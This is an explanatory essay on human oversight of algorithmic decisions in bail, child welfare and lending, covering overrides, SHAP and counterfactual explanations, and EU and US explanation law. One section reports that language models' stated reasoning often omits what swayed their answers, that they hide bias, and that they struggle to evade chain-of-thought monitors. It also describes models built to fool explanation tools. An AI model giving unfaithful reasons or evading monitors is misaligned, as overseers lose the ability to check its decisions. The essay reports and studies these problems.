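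It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes. A defendant in jail cannot skip court, so nobody finds out whether detaining him was necessary. A strict judge may also see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues accounted for strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

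That still requires outcomes that never happened, because the judge detained some of those people. To estimate them, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift, so the judges faced similar defendants. The researchers took everyone below a certain risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among the people released. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released the whole group. They repeated this for each cut-off score. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

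Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than releasing defendants at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released, so the judges as a group detained people who were less risky, on average, than those they released.

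Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so the better judges were not just lucky. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

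The lender would need long records before it could fairly tell an officer that her judgement was worse than the software's and let only its best officers override. With an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they could not reliably measure how well each judge did.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made better bail decisions than a risk assessment tool would have made on its own. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge saw the tool's recommendations in a randomly chosen subset of cases and decided the rest without them. In each case, the judge either demanded cash bail or released the person on a signature. The judge disagreed with the tool in about 30% of cases. Seeing its recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat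 more often, but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The tool would have done worse than the judge mainly because its recommendations would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended.

Random assignment partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes. The cases decided with the tool and those decided without it should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one set, the judge must be demanding unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in the judge's errors with and without the tool, even though they cannot count all the errors in either set. The tool never decided a case alone, so for comparisons with the tool alone they could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data.

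These studies can both be right because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depended on how much risk its designers chose to accept. In the cases that the judge decided without the tool, the tool recommended cash bail about 37% of the time and the judge required bail about 25% of the time, according to the 2024 version of the Wisconsin paper, which covers 1,891 first arrests. An algorithm may rank people better than a judge does and still make worse decisions because its cut-off is too strict. A lender whose officers constantly reverse refusals should check the cut-off before blaming the officers or the model.

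The Wisconsin results also depend on the relative losses in the override condition. For missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judge only if an unnecessary demand for cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, the judge did better even if unnecessary bail counted only 0.35 times as much as releasing someone who then committed such a crime. Below those levels, the data were inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated a rule for when to show the judge the recommendation, a form of selective review. The rule reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point, so selective review does not always bring a large gain.

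The language model Llama 3, given the same facts, also required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so this is weak evidence about how they would do.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation.

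The county later discovered that some database queries were returning zeros instead of real values, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to compare the score that workers saw with the score they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

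The workers had information that many supervisors lack, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including data the tool had failed to read. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the right ones, so the study does not show how workers would cope with a tool that was badly wrong most of the time. The study also measures success by whether workers departed from a miscalculated score, which is not quite the same as whether they made the right decision about the child.

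People may also catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A single catch rate can hide this imbalance. A loan officer who catches 60% of errors might be catching nearly all the mistaken refusals and very few of the mistaken approvals.

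*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That seems reasonable, because a caseworker learns little from a mid-range score. It also means that a fault producing extreme scores would do more damage than one that shifted scores within the middle of the range.

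### Newer evidence from lenders

Several recent studies concern lenders much like the hypothetical one. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. It fully automated its lending decisions in 2021, but after regulators capped interest rates, its AI refused so many applicants that the business could not grow. In mid-2023, it brought back loan officers. The AI still analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

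On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and officers added value in 52% of cases. They often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot measure how many good customers the officers turned away.

The conditions mattered more than the average. Officers added more value when they recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help with repayments. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or did not know the borrower's industry. They also did slightly worse in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly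 on how many of their loans defaulted. After that, the hard-to-record information became more valuable and personal connections did less harm, but complicated cases and tiredness did more harm. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time, but it suggests that holding officers to account for results can improve their overrides but does not relieve overload.

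In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which people evaluating loans worked with a highly accurate algorithm. Decisions improved because of a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons seemed inconsistent with one another. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. When evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often, decisions got worse. The override condition predicts both results for an accurate system, because it makes few errors to correct and frequent overrides are likely to change correct decisions.

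Other studies also find some value in human judgement. *Second Opinions* uses data from the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers raised interest rates even for borrowers who looked identical on paper, and their adjustments predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. In a field experiment on trade credit, where suppliers let customers pay later, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, this reduced credit risk, especially for privately held customers without social media accounts, about whom a machine could presumably get less data. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a human banker at a European savings bank the final say over AI-based investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

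Most of this evidence concerns models that produce a score or a price. Much less comes from trials in which officers work with a general-purpose assistant. Su (2025) registered one such trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*. A bank would give a random group of loan officers an assistant built by training popular general AI models on the bank's lending records. The trial was due to finish in September 2026.

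### Why the results differ

Whether an override improves a decision depends largely on whether the person has useful information that the system lacks. The Allegheny workers had heard the call, the Chinese officers had interviewed the borrower, and Zalando's managers kept up with fashion. The bail judges mostly decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, but most judges did not use them well.

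When a person and an AI system rely on some of the same information, the person can make a worse decision by counting it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, called correlation neglect. In the model, correlation neglect and the amount of shared information jointly determine whether the person alone, the AI alone or the two together will decide best. Suppose an officer worries about an applicant's three missed payments and then sees that the system recommends refusal. She may treat the recommendation as a separate reason to refuse, even though it is based only on the same three payments. She is then too confident in the refusal and less likely to notice evidence in the applicant's favour.

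Whether overrides help also depends on the kind of errors the system makes, not only on how many. A person with access to the same records can see the mistakes caused by a broken database query, but most mistakes made by a good model working from correct data are hard for anyone to see. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, which concern a fact that people could in principle know now, from predictions about what somebody will do. A misread income is a diagnostic error, and an officer can correct it. But if the system recommends a loan to someone with a 3% risk of default, who then loses his job and defaults, there may have been no mistake for the officer to catch. Some of the lender's 100 daily errors will be of this sort, which limits the catch rate however good the officers are.

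The definition of an error also varies between studies. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers were more likely to override an AI's profit-maximising recommendation when they learned that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. These overrides introduced errors if judged by profit, but corrected them if judged by fairness, and perhaps by discrimination law. A lender has to choose its standard before it can judge whether its officers' overrides do more good than harm.

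Overrides are harder to evaluate when the decision itself can change the outcome. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia who could depart from an algorithm's recommended level of supervision. When officers chose stricter supervision, reoffending fell, and when they chose more lenient supervision, it did not change significantly. The officers may have spotted risks that the algorithm missed, but stricter supervision might have reduced reoffending for anyone, in which case the result shows that supervision works and not that the officers picked the right people. A lender has the same problem when a loan officer raises an interest rate, because the higher repayments may cause the default that the officer feared.

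Finally, records of overrides are less complete than they look. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States and found that officers often influence a risk score before any judge sees it, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. Virginia's risk tool includes a question about whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week. One officer did not care whether the work was declared for tax, because he thought the question was about whether the person's time had some structure. A credit officer who enters "permanent job" for a reliable seasonal worker is overriding the system in the same way. The log will record her as agreeing with the system's recommendation, so the lender will attribute her correction, or her mistake, to the system.

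## What an explanation has to contain, and for whom

The value of an explanation depends on who will use it and for what. The same is true of a log. If an officer changes one of a system's inputs and the log then records her as agreeing with the system, that record would satisfy an engineer checking that the software worked, but it would mislead a regulator trying to find out who decided.

Three parties might ask about a refusal. Before the letter goes out, the officer wants to know whether the recommendation is wrong. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and what she can dispute. An auditor or a court may ask two years later what happened and who did what. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) similarly sort recipients into operators, subjects and validators, and add developers, who want to find and fix faults. They point out that a banker usually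 knows the field well but not the technology, while a customer may know little about either.

### One refusal, explained to three people

Suppose the system predicts a 46% risk of default for the applicant whom the data company confused with someone of the same name. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, and much of her predicted risk comes from three payments that the other woman missed.

The officer has 2.4 minutes, so an explanation of how the model weighs 200 variables is useless to her. It would help her to know that the missed payments account for most of the extra risk, and that the data company matched the record on name and town without a date of birth. Software that explains models will not normally supply the detail about the match, because it concerns where an input came from, not the model's reasoning.

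An applicant refused a loan needs an explanation like this: "Our records show three missed payments on a credit card last spring. Without them we would have granted the loan. The record came from this company, and you can dispute it here." She has never had the card, so she can spot the mistake in seconds, which nobody at the lender can do. If the letter had only mentioned "your credit history", she might have assumed the lender meant an old phone bill.

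A court needs to know which version of the model ran and what data it received that morning, because the data company may have corrected the record afterwards. It also needs to know the cut-off and who approved it, what appeared on the officer's screen, what she did, and when the letter was sent. If the same matching rule has harmed other applicants, the court may want their cases too. This would be too much detail for the officer, and the applicant has no general right to see other people's data.

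The lender can draw all three accounts from one set of records, but it cannot send the same text to everyone. A person or a program still has to pick out the few inputs that mattered to this decision.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs, or features. A popular approach uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP.

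Imagine giving the model the applicant's details one at a time and noting how much each one moves the prediction. The size of the move can depend on what the model already knows, so the formula averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a group of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in that group, and *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction given only those features. The sum runs over every possible *S*, including the empty group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

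Suppose the model has only two features, income and missed payments. It predicts a default risk of 10% at baseline, when it knows neither. The prediction is 18% with income alone, 30% with missed payments alone and 46% with both. With two features each order has a weight of one half, so the contributions in percentage points are:

- income: ½ × (18 − 10) + ½ × (46 − 30) = 12;
- missed payments: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (46 − 18) = 24.

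Together they make up the 36 points between the baseline and the final prediction. Income alone would have added 8 points and missed payments alone 20. The other 8 come from the combination of the two, and the formula splits them equally. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a feature which never changes the prediction gets nothing.

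A Shapley value is a feature's fair share of the prediction, and doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose an officer learns that the missed payments belong to someone else. The model's prediction from income alone is 18%, which is below the lender's cut-off, so the lender should grant the loan. But the officer may subtract the missed payments' 24 points from 46%, get 22%, which is still above the cut-off, and wrongly refuse it.

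The contributions also depend on the baseline. The 10% might be the average risk for all applicants. If the lender instead compares the woman only with people it narrowly accepted, and most of them earn as little as she does, her income will contribute almost nothing and the missed payments nearly everything. Neither comparison is wrong, but the reasons in her letter may depend on which one the software firm picked.

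The method leaves some features out, but most models need a value for every feature, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people. If it takes them from applicants at random, it creates people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of mortgage payments, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. If it takes them only from similar applicants, a feature that the model doesn't use can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. The number of groups of features also doubles with each added feature, to about a million for 20 features, so for larger models the software has to estimate the sum from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

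### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed searching for the smallest such change. For a refused application, the software looks for the most similar application that the model would grant. Measuring similarity requires comparing different kinds of change, such as €100 of income and one missed payment, so the paper suggests dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people.

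In the example, giving the applicant an average income would leave her risk at 30%, and the lender would still refuse her. Removing the missed payments would lower her risk to 18% and get her the loan. She can learn this directly from a counterfactual, but not from the figures "12 points and 24 points". A counterfactual also reveals little about the rest of the model, which appeals to lenders. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for operators, validators and subjects alike, and consider attribution methods better suited to developers and validators. Counterfactuals seem right for applicants, but an officer probably also needs to see the source of the data.

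One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The applicant might have been approved if they had missed no payments, asked for a smaller loan, or had a slightly higher income and a different address. If the lender chooses which counterfactual to send, it can leave out the one that mentions the address. Some counterfactuals are useless as advice because they depend on things the applicant can't change, such as their age or a bill they paid late last spring. And if the software firm retrains the model next month, an applicant who did what the letter suggested may still be refused. A lender that presents a counterfactual as advice should be willing to honour it for a stated period.

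### Models simple enough to read

Another option is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. A traditional credit scorecard, for example, adds points for income and years in a job, subtracts points for missed payments, and compares the total with a cut-off, so anyone who can do basic arithmetic can check the result.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to that model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If a simplified model agrees with the lender's system on 90% of applications, 100 applicants on an ordinary day could receive reasons from a model that would have decided their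 cases differently.

Rudin also disputed the belief that opaque models are generally more accurate. For tables with meaningful columns, she found little difference in accuracy once analysts had prepared the data well. She argued that many models often reach about the same accuracy on such data, and that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. She also co-wrote *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an entry in a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Her team combined small, readable subscores into a risk score and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks on the same data.

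One reply is that some tasks, such as reading photographs of payslips, need complicated models. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a neural network can read the payslip and pass the income to a scorecard, leaving a figure that an officer can check. Another reply, from Lipton (2018) in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be as hard to follow as a neural network. The Chinese small-business lender's AI analyses more than 20,000 variables, which is too many for an officer to follow whatever formula it uses.

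Small differences in accuracy also matter when a lender decides a thousand applications a day. If a readable model got 11% of them wrong and an opaque one got 10% wrong, the readable model would give ten more people a day the wrong decision. Readable reasons might let officers and applicants catch more than ten errors a day, but the evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is mixed. For a lender with ordinary financial data, Rudin's argument seems strong enough that the software firm should have to demonstrate the gain from an opaque model before the lender buys it. A scorecard would still have refused the woman with the common name, because it would have deducted the usual points for the missed payments wrongly listed on her record.

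### Explanations that do not match the computation

A lender that buys an opaque model may find that two reputable explanation methods give different reasons for the same refusal. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on several models and datasets and found that they often disagreed, sometimes about which features mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into this at work, and many simply chose the method they liked best. Methods can disagree even when they all work correctly, because they measure slightly different things about the model. But an applicant can receive only one letter, and a lender that tries several methods could send whichever reasons look least embarrassing.

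A software firm could also deceive these methods on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race or gender while the explanations attributed their decisions to harmless features. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered versions of a real case, then fit a simpler model to its outputs. Altered cases often look unlike real ones, so the researchers trained a detector to tell them apart. They then applied the discriminatory rule to real cases and a harmless rule to altered ones. In their tests, one of which used German credit data, the explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

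An auditor who suspects this kind of deception should not rely on the provider's explanations. She can compare outcomes for matched groups of real applicants or inspect the model itself.

### Language models and their stated reasons

A language model can read the whole loan file and write a fluent paragraph of reasons, which seems like an ideal explanation for a busy officer. Many models also produce a "chain of thought", text in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

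Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so an explanation's length is not evidence that it is complete.

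*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test without hints, in which models answered pairs of questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then the same question with the films swapped. Some models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it on only 0.04%.

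So the same model did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The hint test counts only cases where something improper swayed the answer, while the paired questions mostly involve no such influence. The hint test is more relevant to oversight, because an officer needs the explanation most when something improper has affected the recommendation.

A hiring experiment is even closer to the lender's situation. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job candidates whose CVs differed in signs of race and gender. When the prompts included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning, so a reviewer could have found it quickly by comparing interview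 rates between groups, but not by reading the explanations.

Part of the reason may be that a model has no reliable access to its own workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

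*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too difficult to do without writing out the steps. But a model hardly needs to write anything down to refuse a loan to someone with three missed payments, so the reasons it gives may be an afterthought. Newer models have since replaced all those tested in these studies, so the percentages may well have changed, and a lender would have to run such tests on its own system.

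### What the applicant can demand

In the EU, the applicant's main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, companies and regulators disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or reasons for the individual result.

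The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled what an explanation has to contain on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. The Vienna city administration declined to enforce the order because it thought the company had told her enough, and CK went to court again.

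The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires the company to explain to CK the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), ties the duty to her ability to understand and challenge the decision.

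The word "actually" could be a problem for lenders that use opaque models. A plausible paragraph written by a language model, or an attribution that does not match the computation, may describe principles the lender never applied. The Court did not rule on any particular technical method, but a lender that has never tested its explanations against its model would struggle to show that they meet the standard.

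Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, but the Court did not let the company decide this for itself. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must show the disputed information in private to the authority or court, which weighs the applicant's interests against the company's and decides how much she may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. The judgment also dealt with an Austrian rule that normally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret, as datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site, notes. The Court held that a national law cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance.

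The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment means that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a lender to rely on the argument that the right doesn't apply because its officers confirm every refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this dispute because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person confirms them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of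 the main elements of the decision. The lender would therefore have to tell her that an AI system recommended the refusal and that an officer confirmed it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations given under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article's text requires less. "Three missed payments" is plainly a main element of this refusal, but the article does not expressly require the lender to name the data company or describe what would have changed the result.

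The European Parliament and Council postponed part of the Act but not Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably helps few applicants yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market by then covers the whole Act, so read literally it can remove the Article 86 right too.

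US law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender may not say only that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the rule makes no exception for complicated models. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

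The commentary also covers the choice of baseline. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. As with Shapley values, the two methods can produce different reasons for the same person, and the rule allows either.

A US lender does not have to explain how a factor lowered the score or what would have changed the decision. Its letter might refer only to delinquent credit obligations, without telling the woman which debt it meant. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied her credit report and to tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. For a mistake like this one, this information may help her more than a better explanation of the model.

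### What the officer and the auditor get

The AI Act deals with the officer's needs indirectly, through the instructions that the software firm must give the lender. Article 13, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and what could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. When appropriate, they must give the system's performance for specific groups and specifications for its input data.

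Most of this is general information about the system. Officers might learn from it that the model is less accurate for people with irregular incomes, but not that this applicant's record belongs to someone else. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation for each decision, although the lender may need one to answer applicants. A lender should require the software firm by contract to supply a system that can produce these explanations, because the lender will owe them under Article 86 whether or not the software can produce them.

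For the auditor, the Act relies on event logs, which are time-stamped records that a system makes automatically as it runs. A log can show that the model received a credit record at 10:02, returned a risk of 46% a second later and sent the officer a recommendation to refuse, which she confirmed at 10:04. It does not show why the model returned 46%. But if the lender has also kept the input data and that exact version of the model, an expert can rerun the case, change one input at a time and test any explanation the lender offers.

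Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification logs, which must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for credit scoring, so it does not expressly require a record of which officer confirmed a refusal or what she saw. Articles 12 and 13 will apply to credit scoring from the same date as Article 14.

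The draft standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to fill in the detail. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC prepared it in the same series as the draft on oversight, and national standards bodies had until late July 2026 to comment. *prSRPS EN 18229* (ISS, 2025), a page from Serbia's standards body, describes an earlier version of this part that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The committee has since moved transparency and oversight to Part 3. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis for logging, while the European draft connects it to the Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

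The logging draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and usefully includes expected changes that do not happen. If the lender's software is supposed to check a date of birth against every credit record but skips the check for one applicant, the omission is an event that the provider could choose to log. The draft groups events by purpose: those that help analyse hazardous situations, those that may indicate a substantial modification, and those that help the provider or deployer monitor the system. It also covers reassessing which events to log, storing the logs, and protecting both the logs and people's privacy.

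The provider has to decide how much traceability the system needs, based on its purpose and the hazardous situations it could create. If the harm could be irreversible, the logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This requirement is stricter than the Act's general six-month minimum. It matters for credit because an applicant may discover that she was mistaken for her namesake only when a second lender refuses her years later. Whether a wrongful refusal counts as irreversible is debatable, and the provider makes the first assessment.

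The draft defines traceability more narrowly than a court might want. Traceability there means being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. The system that refused the woman would pass that test, because it ran the version sold, for its intended purpose, on the data it received.

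Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an institution needs a record of reasoning as it occurred, not a summary written afterwards. His system splits a decision into steps of defined types, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a finding, and writes each result to a ledger during the process. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changes to old entries can be detected. In a test on 11 appeals about insurance cover for medical treatment, two simpler ways of prompting a language model got five and six cases wrong without alerting a person, while Seck's system sent its wrong answers for human review.

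Eleven cases are too few to establish much, and Seck does not claim that the design satisfies any particular law. Separating the steps gives an auditor more to check, because she can compare the retrieved record with the original and the rule check with the rule. The fingerprints show that nobody has changed the ledger since the system wrote it, but they cannot show that the reason a language model recorded was the real one.

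## Whether explanations help supervisors catch errors

Under the EU's AI Act, supervisors of high-risk systems should be able to interpret the output correctly. This rule and many like it rest on the hypothesis that a supervisor who sees the reasons for a recommendation will accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Many researchers start from the same idea. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), for example, write that a language model's explanations can help physicians understand and verify the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

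For the lender, the hypothesis means that explanations should raise the officers' catch rate and lower their false override rate. But explanations might instead make officers more likely to accept every recommendation, so that they override fewer right ones but also catch fewer wrong ones. The table uses invented rates to compare the two effects on a day with 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones.

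| What officers see | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Explanation that makes them readier to agree | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| Explanation that makes errors easier to spot | 80 | 18 | 38 |

The explanation that makes officers more willing to agree with the system reduces the day's errors from 85 to 78. A lender that looked only at the total would conclude that oversight had improved, even though its officers now miss 60 of the system's errors instead of 40.

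Experimenters can avoid this mistake because they know the right answers. They give people some cases where the AI is right and some where it is wrong, vary what they see, and compare their accuracy within each set. Many also test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

The usual test judges people's decisions to follow an AI by whether its advice turned out to be correct. This works better for facts that somebody can look up than for predictions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that the AI recommends granting. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the test counts the loan officer as right to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second.

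### Early results

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people working with an AI to judge the sentiment of texts and answer logic questions. According to Fok and Weld, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, even when they saw only its recommendation and confidence. Adding explanations did not measurably improve their performance further, and tended to make people trust the AI whether or not it was right.

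The same year, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can rely on the AI, for instance by having them decide first. It reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld note that such measures also take time and effort and can make people less satisfied with the system.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them typically reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the people and increased it when the people were better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no average loss.

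### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld proposed an explanation for these scattered results, which is that explaining an AI's answer improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who doubts this has to solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow the line and see within seconds if it crosses a wall. If it does, she still has to solve the maze, because there may be another route, but she has to do this only when the AI's route is wrong.

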